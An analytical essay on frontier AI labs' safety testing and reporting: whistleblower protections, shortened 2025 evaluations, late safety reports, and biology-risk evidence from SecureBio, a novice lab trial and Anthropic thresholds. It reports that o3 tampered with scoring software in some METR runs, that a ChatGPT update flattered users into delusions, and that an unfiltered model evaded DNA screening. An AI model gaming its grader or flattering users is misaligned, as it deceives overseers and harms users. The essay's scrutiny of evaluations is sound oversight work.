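Achiam still had a point, because the letter doesn't say who decides whether a process is adequate or has failed, so in practice the employee would decide. Even thezvi, who sympathized with the signatories, thought the fourth principle went too far, though he wanted companies at least to promise not to sue people who raised the alarm. But Achiam's alternative would also withhold much harmless information, such as the number of days a team had for a biology test, which may be confidential but wouldn't help anyone make a weapon. A rule that separated hazardous details from embarrassing ones would have addressed his objection better than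 the letter's general warning against unnecessary disclosure.

Two of the signatories soon backed a more limited arrangement. In *Letter from OpenAI Whistleblowers*, Saunders and Kokotajlo (2024) urged California to pass SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers to publish their safety protocols. They argued that a lab's employees would be the first to know if it was doing something seriously unsafe. They also praised the bill for allowing companies to redact sensitive information and for protecting only disclosures to government officials. An employee could then give an official hazardous details without making them public, but the public would depend on that official to understand the warning and act on it.

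### Saunders's testimony

Saunders worked for three years at OpenAI on how humans could understand and control AI systems, then resigned in February 2024. On 17 September, he appeared before a Senate Judiciary subcommittee. He wrote in *Written Testimony of William Saunders* (2024) that OpenAI's new model, o1, was the first to show "steps towards biological weapons risk". The model could help experts plan how to reproduce a known biological threat. This is a narrower claim than saying that it could help a novice make a weapon or help anyone design a new one.

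OpenAI had announced o1 only days before the hearing, seven months after Saunders left, so he was probably relying on what the company had published. If so, OpenAI's testing had worked here, because the company had found the capability and reported it. Saunders credited the company with pioneering aspects of such tests.

Saunders said OpenAI had "repeatedly prioritized deployment over rigor" and saw a real risk that it would miss important dangerous capabilities in later models. He did not explain how this would happen, but elicitation takes time, and a fixed launch date limits how much of it testers can do. He thought the whole industry was under pressure to move fast.

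His statement did not identify a test that OpenAI had cut short, but the safety testing for one launch was already in public dispute. The Washington Post's *Senator joins growing calls for OpenAI to prove it's not silencing staff* (2024) cited the newspaper's earlier report that the company had rushed GPT-4o's safety testing to meet a May release date. An OpenAI representative had said that the company "squeezed" the testing into a week. A spokesperson replied that OpenAI "didn't cut corners", though the launch had been stressful for its teams. Both statements could be true if a week was enough, but judging that would require knowing which tests the staff had planned, which they ran and how much elicitation they did.

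In June, Saunders and the other signatories had asked companies to let employees speak about risks. In his testimony, he asked Congress for a clear point of contact for employees with concerns, and for laws to protect them. He also wanted regulation to require third-party testing before and after a model's release, so that the public would not have to wait for an employee to come forward. The results would be shared, though he did not say with whom. He supported an independent oversight organisation and mandatory transparency, both of which Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley had proposed.

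Another witness, Helen Toner, had served on OpenAI's board until November 2023. Hendrix (2024), in *Transcript*, reports that she asked for transparency requirements, third-party audits, stronger whistleblower protection, research funding, more technical expertise in government and clearer rules on liability. Her list overlapped heavily with that of Saunders, who had worked on a research team.

### OpenAI's replies and what companies adopted

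OpenAI first responded to the open letter in general terms, with spokesperson Lindsey Held saying the company was proud of its safety record and agreed that rigorous debate was crucial. She pointed to an anonymous integrity hotline and a new safety and security committee. Ziegler answered that it was very hard to tell from outside how seriously OpenAI took its commitments on safety evaluations.

The company was more specific with the senators. In a letter covered by Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says 'Dedicated' to Safety in Letter to US Lawmakers* (2024), Kwon promised not to enforce non-disparagement agreements, again except for mutual ones. Another spokesperson said company policy protected employees' right to raise issues with any government agency. These replies dealt with the first principle and part of the second, but did not offer the protection for public disclosure included in the fourth.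 OpenAI also lobbied against SB 1047, although Saunders and Kokotajlo argued that the company had already voluntarily agreed to most of what the bill required.

According to AIWI's record of adoption, which runs to early 2026, companies have made the most progress on the first principle, with both OpenAI and Anthropic removing non-disparagement terms from their standard agreements. But in a January 2026 index by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, only Anthropic got full marks for stating explicitly that such agreements cannot block safety-related whistleblowing. OpenAI and Google scored 7 out of 10, while Meta and xAI scored 0. On the second principle, OpenAI and Anthropic have anonymous hotlines, but AIWI describes no channel that reaches a company's board, regulators and an independent organisation, as the letter asked. On the third, OpenAI published a policy in October 2024 that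 affirms the right to report to government agencies, which falls short of the freedom to raise concerns with the public. AIWI records no company that has accepted the fourth principle, and the researchers OpenAI dismissed in 2026 had no such promise to rely on.

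## Shortened tests and missing safety reports in 2025

On 11 April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had recently given its own staff and outside groups just days to evaluate its newest models. The change went beyond the single launch disputed in 2024, that of GPT-4o. Eight people familiar with the matter told the newspaper that testing was less thorough and less well resourced than before, according to Investing.com's *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025).

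Windows Central's *OpenAI is reportedly prioritizing shiny products over safety processes (again)* quotes one person familiar with the testing of o3, a reasoning model OpenAI was about to release. The person thought OpenAI had tested more thoroughly when the technology was less important, and called the new haste "reckless". Testers had up to six months with GPT-4, which came out in March 2023, and one source said they had found dangerous capabilities two months into testing.

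Testers had access to GPT-4 for up to six months, but they may not have spent all of that time testing it. OpenAI also released models less often then. The two-month discovery is stronger evidence against short tests. Testers have more experience now and may know where to look, but if they needed two months to find something in GPT-4, they could easily miss something similar in a few days of testing a stronger model.

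The sources' most specific complaint was about biology. OpenAI had promised to give models extra training to test how much they could help someone make a biological weapon, which requires custom datasets and outside experts. According to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*, the Financial Times found that OpenAI had run these tests only on older, less capable models. The company's early 2025 safety report on o3-mini included such a result for GPT-4o but none for its newer models.

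OpenAI replied that automation had made its tests more efficient. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness. OpenAI also said there was no standard requirement for the special training, and that it followed best practice and documented its methods openly.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who had refused to sign OpenAI's exit agreement the year before, blamed the lack of regulation. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in 'reckless' AI push* reports that he said no law required the companies to tell the public what their models could do, and that all of them were in a hurry.

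### Too little time for elicitation

OpenAI released o3 and a smaller model, o4-mini, on 16 April, five days after the story. In the *o3 and o4-mini System Card*, OpenAI (2025) disclosed that METR, the nonprofit evaluator, had tested the models for 15 days. METR thought this was short. TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test* quotes METR as saying that it had used only "simple agent scaffolds" and expected that more elicitation could produce higher scores.

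A scaffold is the software around a model that lets it use tools, keep track of its work and try again. Testers improve it by reading through failed attempts and fixing what went wrong, which takes time. Pattern Labs, a security company that also tested o3, found that the model treated minor setbacks as serious failures and abandoned its strategy. The model solved none of the company's four hard challenges. A better scaffold might have kept the model from abandoning its strategy, but testers would have to build one to find out.

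OpenAI's network-attack tests show how much a model's result can depend on the help it gets. Neither o3 nor o4-mini could complete either of two simulated attacks unaided or with a rough plan, but both completed them fairly reliably when OpenAI gave them part of the code for a solution. In the easier attack, o4-mini reached the last step without help but failed to carry it out properly. OpenAI concluded from these failures that the models did not pose a high risk of autonomous operations. That was reasonable on the evidence it had, but another week of elicitation might change the result for a model that fails at the last step.

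Testers also need time to check apparent successes. METR found that o3 cheated in about 1% of its attempts. In 5 of 24 runs of a task to speed up a computation on a graphics chip, it tampered with the scoring software. METR counted these runs as failures. Its main result was each model's time horizon, the length of task the model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. The time horizon was about an hour and a half for o3 and an hour and a quarter for o4-mini, and both already exceeded METR's projections.

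OpenAI's summary of METR's work in the card mentions the 15 days, the cheating and METR's view that testing a finished model supports only limited assurances. It leaves out two points from METR's own report, that the time was short and that METR expected higher scores. Elsewhere in the card, OpenAI does warn that its results are lower bounds.

A shortfall in elicitation matters most when a model is close to a threshold, and OpenAI described its models as "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats, which would make them High under its safety framework. In one biology test, ProtocolQA, the models had to correct errors in 108 laboratory procedures. Only one version of o3, with web access and without refusals, beat the median expert score of 42%, and it stayed below the experts' consensus score of 54%. METR (2025) later singled out this test as especially important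 because o3 had exceeded the expert baselines in OpenAI's other three biology evaluations. More elicitation on this test could therefore have affected how OpenAI classified the model.

### Testing an earlier version

Labs keep training a model until shortly before its release, so outside testers often get a "checkpoint", a copy saved earlier in training. A former member of OpenAI's technical staff told the Financial Times that it was bad practice to release a model different from the one tested. OpenAI said its checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models.

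The o3 system card partly supports each side. OpenAI ran automated tests throughout training, repeated them on the versions it intended to launch, and gave outside testers access to those versions. But METR's 15 days of work covered earlier checkpoints, and OpenAI's summary of that work gives no separate score for the launch version. The complaint is therefore weaker against the automated tests than against slower testing, which is harder to repeat in the last days before a launch.

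OpenAI could easily show how much the later training changed the model by running the same tests on the checkpoint and the launch version and publishing both sets of scores. If the scores differ no more than they would between repeated runs of one model, "nearly identical" is a fair description.

Earlier versions are also worth testing. *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025), which the nonprofit METR published three months before the dispute, recommended more early testing and better forecasting instead of more testing just before release. By then, a lab's own staff may already be using the model, and thieves could have stolen it. An early test can warn of these dangers, but only a test of the final version can confirm what customers will get.

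### Fine-tuned versions

Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on examples of a particular kind of task. OpenAI already used further training to make "helpful-only" versions of o3 and o4-mini, which answer dangerous questions instead of refusing and so show what the models can do without refusals. For a task-specific version, testers also train the model to be good at the dangerous task itself, which shows how much better it could become with training.

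Steven Adler, who had led dangerous capability testing at OpenAI, wrote about this subject shortly before the Financial Times story. In *AI companies should be safety-testing the most capable versions of their models*, Adler (2025) praised OpenAI as the only company that had committed to testing task-specific versions, but he could not tell from its published reports whether it was doing so. He wanted all the leading companies to run these tests, and suggested intermediate steps for any that were unwilling or unable. He added in the comments that companies sometimes have specialised models for internal use and don't seem to test those either.

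Kokotajlo commented there that he had raised the point in 2022, when his team was starting work on dangerous capability evaluations. He told colleagues the whole effort would be "worse than useless" if fine-tuning never became an important part of it. They agreed and expected to get to it eventually, but almost three years later fine-tuning was still not standard practice.

OpenAI changed the commitment on 15 April, four days after the Financial Times story. Its first framework, from December 2023, had included fine-tuning models for dangerous capabilities before testing them. In the new version, OpenAI asks testers to approximate what a realistic attacker could get out of the model, and mentions fine-tuning as an example of what to do "if the weights will be released". (The weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who has them can train it further.) Adler accused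 the company of "quietly reducing its safety commitments" because its list of changes didn't mention this one. He also said he was glad overall to see the framework updated, as Fortune (2025) reported.

Whether the change was a mistake depends on which attackers OpenAI should plan for. A test without fine-tuning fairly measures what a customer could do if they can only send prompts to the model. A thief who had stolen the weights could fine-tune it, and William Saunders had testified only months earlier about weak internal security at OpenAI. Some customers can also fine-tune models through a company's own service, although the new framework lists opening such a service as a change that may require new testing. Adler's approach would cover all these cases and give an early indication of what the next model might do without special training, but it would cost more and might overstate the danger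 from ordinary customers.

OpenAI later ran such tests on gpt-oss-120b before releasing the model's weights in August 2025. Its "malicious fine-tuning" experiments examined how dangerous an attacker could make the model. METR, which reviewed OpenAI's methods, reported that the company ran these experiments in light of advice from METR and other outside reviewers. METR had made 17 recommendations, including seven on elicitation. The tests fit the narrower rule in the new framework, because OpenAI was about to release the weights to everyone, but they don't show that the company had kept the broader promise for its closed models.

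Even some employees seem to have had trouble following what OpenAI had promised. Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly* reported in April that Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, who had taken over the Preparedness team the previous July, had left that role weeks before this became public. A former employee told Obsolete that they could never really tell what the company had promised, whether it had done it, or who was responsible, because safety procedures were so compartmentalised.

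### Models released before their reports

Readers could at least dispute the contents of the o3 card, but three other models released in 2025 had no public safety report at launch.

| Model | Developer | First public release | First report | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Google | 25 March 2025 | 16 April 2025 | 22 days |
| GPT-4.1 | OpenAI | 14 April 2025 | No system card | – |
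| Grok 4 | xAI | 9 July 2025 | 20 August 2025 | 42 days |

Google said that the first release of Gemini 2.5 Pro was "experimental" and that it would publish a model card when the model became generally available. It said it had already run safety tests. It published the card earlier than that, while the model was still in preview, but critics said it lacked detail. An experimental model is likely to change, and its card may change too, but that's a weak reason to withhold the results of finished tests when people outside Google can already use the model.

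OpenAI first offered GPT-4.1 to software developers, without a safety report. The company said that GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model and so would not get its own report. Briefly's *OpenAI just gave itself wiggle room on safety* noted that this departed from the company's usual practice. Two months earlier, ahead of an international AI summit in Paris, OpenAI (2025) had listed "transparent reporting" among the ways it was advancing safety. In May, when OpenAI added the model to ChatGPT, Heidecke argued that it introduced no new ways of interacting with a model and was no more intelligent than o3.

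The framework that OpenAI published the day after GPT-4.1's release is consistent with this position. It applies to a new model if the model could plausibly reach a threshold that existing safeguards don't cover. The Safety Advisory Group decides in doubtful cases. OpenAI promises to publish results for "major deployments" but doesn't define the term, so in practice it also decides which models' results become public.

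Heidecke's argument makes sense if a new model is worse at every dangerous task than one OpenAI has already tested and released, since a long report would then add little. But a model can be less capable overall and still better at one kind of task. OpenAI had advertised GPT-4.1 for coding, which is closely related to hacking, so its cybersecurity scores would have been useful. One page comparing its dangerous capability scores with those of o3 would have been enough to support the company's claim.

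xAI's delay was the longest, and it drew criticism from safety staff at rival labs. Boaz Barak, a Harvard professor working on safety at OpenAI, wrote in July that he respected xAI's engineers but considered its handling of safety completely irresponsible. Samuel Marks, a safety researcher at Anthropic, called the launch without documentation reckless. He acknowledged that other labs' practices had problems too, but said that those labs did at least assess their models and publish something. Both men worked for competitors, so they had an interest in the comparison. Their main charge was nevertheless easy to check, because anyone could see that there was no report.

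Dan Hendrycks, an adviser to xAI, responded that the company had run dangerous capability evaluations on Grok 4. The public could not assess that claim until the model card appeared six weeks after the launch, too late to warn the model's first users. xAI gave no detailed public reason for the delay. The newsletter writer thezvi, in *AI #132 Part 2*, called the company's safety framework "no good very bad".

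### Whether faster tests are worse tests

OpenAI is right that automation saves time. Software can ask a model hundreds of questions in hours and repeat them for each new version, which would help address the complaint about checkpoints. OpenAI's 2025 framework presents automated tests as a response to more frequent releases and promises "periodic deeper dives" to check whether the automated scores are reliable.

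If a model stays below the warning level on the automated tests, the Safety Advisory Group may conclude that it is below the threshold and recommend nothing further. The model may then never undergo the slower tests that could reveal what the automated ones missed, so an underestimate would tend to go uncorrected.

OpenAI could address this by taking a few models that passed quickly and giving a separate team two or three months to try to get higher scores from them. Days of testing would be enough if the scores barely moved, but the critics would be right if they rose past a warning level. It would also help if OpenAI published when testers got access to each model, when they finished and how much working time they spent. It has published some of this, such as METR's 15 days and scores for several versions of o3. The card's account of the biology tests omits how long they took and how much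 further work would have raised the scores. The Financial Times's sources haven't published evidence on that either, so the claim that shorter tests missed a dangerous capability in o3 remains unproven.

More time for testing also doesn't help if nobody thinks to run the right test. In spring 2025, OpenAI released an update that made ChatGPT so flattering that it encouraged some users' delusions. Adler (2025) wrote in *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now?* that the company had not run the tests that would have caught this. The behaviour is not among the severe harms the framework covers, but the update went through the same testing and release process.

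Every lab has a reason to keep testing short, because a company that tests for an extra month may launch after its rivals. On the day o3 came out, Adler proposed a "minimum testing period" for frontier models. If every developer had to wait equally long, none would fall behind by testing carefully. But a fixed period could be too long for a minor update and too short for a model with a new kind of ability, and a company could let most of it pass without serious testing. Adler's rule would work better if companies also had to disclose how they used the time.

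### Practice in 2026

OpenAI published the system card for GPT-6 Astra on the day it began releasing the model, while the safety reports for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 came out after those models were released. Companies now also have legal reasons to avoid such delays, since California and the European Union require reports on the most capable models.

Outside testers still run short of time. The UK AI Security Institute, for example, did not have time to finish its tests of Astra. METR, which described a similar problem with o3, has continued to assess OpenAI's models, including GPT-5.6 Sol.

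OpenAI was willing to delay Astra. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) described the August pause as possibly the first public case of a leading lab slowing a model specifically over cyber concerns. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had not previously paused aspects of development for safety reasons. The pause is evidence against the claim that OpenAI always puts speed first. But it was meant to give the company time to strengthen safeguards, which is different from giving testers more time with the model.

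## Biology: what published test results can and cannot show

The nonprofit SecureBio tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release in June 2026 and published its own account of the results. Sol scored higher than any human expert on all four of SecureBio's knowledge tests. These scores are good evidence that the model can answer hard biology questions, but much weaker evidence that it would help someone make a weapon, because most of that work happens in a laboratory.

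### SecureBio's test of GPT-5.6 Sol

OpenAI switched off the filters that normally block hazardous biology requests and gave SecureBio several checkpoints of Sol. SecureBio mainly reports results for the checkpoint that represented the launch version. It also tested a "railfree" variant, which had no filters and did not refuse requests. Steven Adler had asked labs in 2025 to test a different kind of version, one with extra training in biology. OpenAI suggested ways to get Sol's best performance, but SecureBio chose its own methods.

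SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* covers question-and-answer tests, long tasks on a computer, and conversations between the model and expert biologists. SecureBio used the scores of PhD-level experts as the baseline for the questions. On three of the four question sets, Sol beat every model SecureBio had previously tested. It improved most on World-Class Bio, a test of niche knowledge that only a handful of specialists have, scoring 68%, about nine percentage points above GPT-5.5.

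The size of that improvement is uncertain. In its earlier report on GPT-5.5, SecureBio reported a score of 53.2% for that model on the same test, which would make the gain almost 15 points. The earlier score was for a pre-release checkpoint, so a later version or different supporting software may explain why the two reports differ, but SecureBio doesn't explain the difference in its summary of the Sol test. Comparisons with the expert baseline also need some care, because experts often answered only some of the questions. The one expert who outscored GPT-5.5 on World-Class Bio had answered only two questions.

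Sol scored about 54% on a virology test when SecureBio ran it and 55.5% when OpenAI did, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026). SecureBio supplied the questions both times, so the close agreement suggests that OpenAI ran the test properly, but it doesn't show that the test measures the right thing.

In the computer tasks, Sol had to plan, write code and use biological software. In one test, it had to rebuild published biological AI tools from the scientific papers describing them, and it recovered an average of 82% of their published performance. On a protein-design test, it had the best results of any model on every task it attempted but refused the highest-level planning steps. Another test covered the screening that DNA manufacturers use to catch dangerous orders. The railfree variant found a way past one screening system in most attempts, a new record. SecureBio described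 the method as already known and inconvenient in practice. The launch version refused the task outright.

SecureBio's scientists then asked the railfree variant questions. They judged that it gave experts meaningful help on work with both legitimate and harmful uses, although it still needed human judgement. This is the opinion of a small group. In the same exercise for GPT-5.5, three scientists conducted about 22 hours of conversation.

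SecureBio also tested Sol's safeguards after the model's limited release. Sol answered 99% of the harmless prompts but refused only 66% of the high-risk ones, while the best models refuse over 90%.

OpenAI presumably didn't welcome the 66% result, so its publication is some evidence that SecureBio follows its own rules on independence. Under these rules, SecureBio shows a developer its report before publication. The developer may identify confidential business information for redaction but may not remove results because they are unfavourable. SecureBio itself withholds hazardous material and states whether any redaction affects its conclusions. It accepts money from some companies to cover testing costs, but never on terms that depend on the results, and it promises to disclose the funding.

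These rules don't give SecureBio control over what it gets to test. SecureBio complains in *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* that access varies between developers, that companies often set the scope of the tests, and that nothing requires them to act on what testers find. It had access to GPT-5.5 for one week and did not systematically try to break the model's safeguards in that time, so it could not tell whether a highly motivated user would get around them. GPT-5.5 also refused so many of the protein-design tasks that SecureBio could draw few conclusions about the model's ability. Sometimes the model said it was refusing and then gave part of the answer anyway, so counting refusals can make a model look safer than it is.

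SecureBio did not measure whether people with Sol achieve more in a laboratory than people without it.

### From a test score to a real danger

Knowledge questions provide the evidence that is easiest to collect but least direct about whether a model could help someone build a weapon. A high score shows that a model can answer questions that an expert wrote. That ability helps an attacker with little training only if the attacker knows what to ask, can recognise a wrong answer, and can carry out the right one by hand.

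*Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* (Ho and Berg, 2025), a review for the research group Epoch AI, covered the tests of eight AI developers. Ho and Berg argued that a low score is good evidence that a model adds little risk, but that a high score is highly ambiguous. Most of the public tests had also become saturated, meaning that models scored too high for the tests to distinguish between them. OpenAI now suspects that two of its own tests are saturated. The best GPT-5.6 model scored lower than GPT-5.5 on both, and OpenAI thinks the difference could be noise.

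Tasks on a computer are better evidence in one respect, because the model does more of the work and the user needs to know less. But someone still has to make the design in a laboratory and it has to work there. SecureBio grades some of its protein designs with prediction software, so a model can score very well without anyone knowing whether the protein would function. OpenAI has partly avoided this problem by asking models to predict the results of experiments scientists have already done. In one such test, Sol's predictions had a correlation of 0.529 with the measured results, almost the same as GPT-5.5's 0.528 and below OpenAI's preliminary limit of 0.600.

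The most direct evidence comes from trials that give volunteers a laboratory and compare those who have a model with those who don't. But the volunteers work with safe substitutes and equipment they didn't have to pay for. An attacker may have to acquire a laboratory without attracting attention, which virologists consider expensive and difficult, though Ho and Berg point out that quite a lot of people already have access to one.

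A company can ask a new model hundreds of questions in an afternoon, but a laboratory trial takes months to run and analyse. By the time the results are out, the company has usually released a stronger model.

### A trial with 153 novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this kind. The researchers recruited 153 people in the Boston area, mostly undergraduates, with at most two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant techniques. An independent statistician randomly assigned 77 to use AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The models came from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google and ran without safety classifiers.

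The participants worked alone in a laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. They used a harmless substitute to attempt five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. They got goals but no instructions, and had to choose the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

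The main result was the share of people who completed the three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. In the group with AI models, 4 of 77 people (5.2%) completed all three, compared with 5 of 76 (6.6%) in the internet group.

These numbers are too small to show that the models were useless. One more success in the AI group would have made the two rates almost equal, and two more would have reversed the order. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with anything from the models cutting the success rate by about three quarters to more than doubling it.

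Hong and colleagues had planned for much higher success rates, 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. At the actual rates, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success (a rise in the success rate from 6.6% to about 12%), so it can't rule out an effect of that size.

The researchers then combined the results of all five tasks in a statistical model to get a more sensitive estimate. They measured uplift as the success rate with AI divided by the rate without it, so 1 means no effect. For a typical task of this kind, they estimated an uplift of 1.42 (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62), which would raise a success rate of 10% to about 14%, or 50% to 71%.

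The interval includes 1, so the estimate doesn't establish that the models helped. The statistical model did give an 85.5% probability of some benefit, and other results also suggest one. People with AI got further at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. At growing cells, 68.8% of them succeeded, compared with 55.3% of people without AI, a difference just short of conventional statistical significance. But the researchers chose the combined analysis after seeing how few people had finished, which makes it weaker evidence than the comparison they had registered in advance. I think the models probably helped a little and a very large effect is unlikely, at least for these people and models.

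The trial is much weaker evidence about the models of late 2026. Participants used systems such as o3 and Claude Opus 4, and GPT-5 became available only about two weeks before the trial ended. The models often gave them wrong DNA sequences and the wrong materials for the assembly task. Newer models may make fewer such mistakes. GPT-5.5, for example, scored higher than the median expert on SecureBio's computer tasks, which include designing DNA fragments. People may also have become better at using AI. In the trial, 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image for the model to examine, and both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

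Better test scores don't necessarily mean more help for novices. o3 scored 44% on SecureBio's virology test, about twice the expert average of 22.1%, but in the trial by Hong and colleagues, participants who could use it finished no more often than the others. Someone would have to repeat the trial with current models to find out whether this has changed. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results as a worst-case estimate.

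The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI and Anthropic, helped fund the trial. It and another funder each had a representative on the advisory board that authorised publication. The funders had no authority over the design, and the advance registration and blind assessment give further reason not to suspect them of influencing the result.

### Anthropic's CB-1 and CB-2

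Anthropic uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain and then use weapons that could cause catastrophic damage. *CB Threat Models*, a summary of Anthropic's policy, explains that this threshold concerns known weapons, while CB-2 concerns new ones. Anthropic treated Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2. It later treated Claude Sonnet 5.5 as CB-1 too and released it with the same protections.

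The trial found no clear benefit for novices, but it could not rule one out, so it does not contradict the decision to treat models as able to help them. Anthropic first activated its stronger protections for Claude Opus 4, one of the models in the trial, because it could no longer confidently rule out such help. In 2025, Ho and Berg did not think the labs' tests provided strong evidence that AI could enable amateurs to make biological weapons, but they thought Anthropic was largely justified in taking the precaution.

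The claim that a model has not reached CB-2 is harder to assess, partly because Anthropic has changed the definition. ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification* records that the threshold used to concern help for moderately resourced teams with expert support. Under the new wording, a model must be able to replace world-leading specialists throughout the development of a new weapon. Anthropic calls this a clarification, but it looks to me like a higher threshold, since a model could help a team of experts a great deal without being able to replace the best of them.

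In the system card for Claude Mythos 5, published in June after the wording changed, Anthropic wrote that the model without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. It still judged that the model had not crossed CB-2, but called this judgement much less clear than for earlier models. The old wording would have made that conclusion harder to defend.

OpenAI took a similar position on Sol, which it treated as High but not Critical in biology. Its Critical level covers helping an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat. The two companies used different tests, so readers can't tell from their similar positions whether Sol or Opus 5 is more dangerous.

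### What a reader can check

A reader of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 card who also has SecureBio's summary can check some of the case for this classification.

| Part of the case | What a reader can check | What a reader must take on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Scores | OpenAI's virology score is close to SecureBio's | Scores on OpenAI's private tests |
| Questions | Their number, format and general subject | Whether they resemble the problems an attacker would face |
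| Expert baseline | The size of most expert groups and the score OpenAI used | Whether the experts were well chosen and tried hard |
| Elicitation | OpenAI varied the prompts and supporting software | Whether more effort would have raised the scores |
| Safeguards | SecureBio's refusal rates | Whether the safeguards cover everyone with access |
| Classification | Which scores passed OpenAI's limits | How OpenAI weighed them against its other evidence |

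SecureBio's results also require some trust. According to its *2025 in Review*, World-Class Bio and SecureBio's molecular biology test are not public, so outsiders can't judge the questions. SecureBio has a good reason to keep them private, which is to keep them out of training data. It doesn't give developers the solutions, and it withholds another set of questions from everyone to check whether models do suspiciously well on the rest.

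A recent disclosure by Anthropic shows why it matters who has access. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the company had left contractors' conversations without these filters. Anthropic acknowledged that before April 2026 an attacker could probably have got a job with one of its vendors. It searched the conversations with one of its own models, which flagged 1,197 as high risk. Most came from Anthropic's own teams or from deliberate safety testing. Staff read the remaining 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse. That is reassuring if the search was good, but outsiders can't repeat it, and test scores would not have revealed the gap to them.

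### What a full report would contain

McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, proposed a reporting standard for question-based tests in chemistry and biology, after consulting 23 experts from government, universities, civil society and AI companies. It is a checklist of 28 items, of which at most 23 apply to any one test, because some are alternatives. A full report would contain:

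- the threat that the test relates to, the results that would indicate or rule out a dangerous capability, and a sample question with an answer
- the number and type of questions, how the authors wrote the grading criteria, and who or what graded the answers
- the exact version of the model, the safeguards active during the test, and the elicitation methods
- average or best scores, the number of runs, the uncertainty, and results under other conditions
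- the human baseline, including how the testers recruited the experts and got them to do their best, or a reason for not having one
- the company's conclusion, the results that would have changed it, and a forecast of how capable models will be in the near future

The last part of the checklist also covers how long staff had to interpret the results before deployment and whether there were notable disagreements about what the results meant. Insiders at OpenAI had complained about this kind of problem, and so far the public has learned of it mostly from them.

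STREAM assesses the report, not the test itself. A company could meet every STREAM criterion while using a test that has little to do with weapons, but its report would give readers enough information to notice.

Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, applied the checklist to the reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which were chosen because they were among the most detailed available. All three graders had helped write the standard. They let the companies' safety teams respond before they finalised the grades.

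OpenAI at least partly met 11 of the 20 applicable items for one of its tests, but only 8 of 22 for another. Anthropic met at most 11 of 23 for any test, and Google at most 5 of 19. If each item is judged by the best example in any of the reports, the companies together met 16 of the 23 at least partly, including 8 fully, so they could improve considerably by copying one another. None of them published a sample question or full details of elicitation, or specified concrete results that would have changed its conclusion.

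Some omissions affected what readers would conclude. OpenAI used an easier format of the virology test, with a single correct answer, and reported that o3 and the older o1 both scored 59%, which suggests no progress. When SecureBio required models to identify every correct answer, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. Google compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with its own earlier models. When Reed and colleagues added human experts' scores, Gemini outscored the experts on three of six tests and plausibly matched them on the others, although the virology comparison used different formats for the humans and the model.

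These grades are from spring 2025 and cover only question-based tests, so they shouldn't be taken to describe current practice. In the GPT-5.6 card, OpenAI uses SecureBio's harder format and publishes, for each test, the score it treats as a warning sign. OpenAI is still vague about elicitation on the question-based tests, saying only that it tried various methods, "including scaffolding and prompting where relevant".

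### Whether a detailed report helps attackers

Companies' argument for secrecy is strongest in biology. From a published test question, a reader can learn that a particular step in making a weapon is difficult, and the answer may explain how to get past it. Someone could use details of elicitation to get better answers from a model. An attacker choosing between models could use even a score, or a report that one of them refuses only 66% of high-risk prompts.

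McCaslin and colleagues accept that companies should leave sensitive details out of their public reports. They propose that companies give those details to an independent organisation, such as a government AI institute, and include a statement from it in the report. The method and score could then be public while only vetted reviewers see the dangerous questions. Reed and colleagues suggest removing the most sensitive parts of a sample question, such as the name of a pathogen, as OpenAI did in a 2024 study.

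Most of the checklist would not need such treatment. For example, Ho and Berg found that Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4 left out the range of possible scores on one test, which would have been safe to publish. The test measured how much the model helped people plan to acquire a biological weapon, and Anthropic set fivefold uplift as a sign of significant additional risk. People without the model scored 25%, so fivefold uplift would mean a score of 125%, which makes sense only if scores can exceed 100%.

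SecureBio's result on DNA screening shows that a tester can report even a sensitive finding this way. Readers learn that the railfree model succeeded and that its method was already known and would be inconvenient to use, but not what the method was.

The proposal works less well for scores and refusal rates, which can point attackers towards a model without revealing any biology. A short delay before the tester publishes them could give the company time to repair a weak safeguard. Withholding them permanently would also keep them from customers, officials and other researchers, while a determined attacker could learn much the same by trying several models.

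When details stay secret, the review's value to the public depends on how much the reviewer could see. If the company chose which tests the reviewer could examine and allowed only a week, the reviewer's assurance that everything was in order would add little to the company's own.

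## Autonomy: METR's assessments of GPT-5.6 Sol and of Anthropic's research

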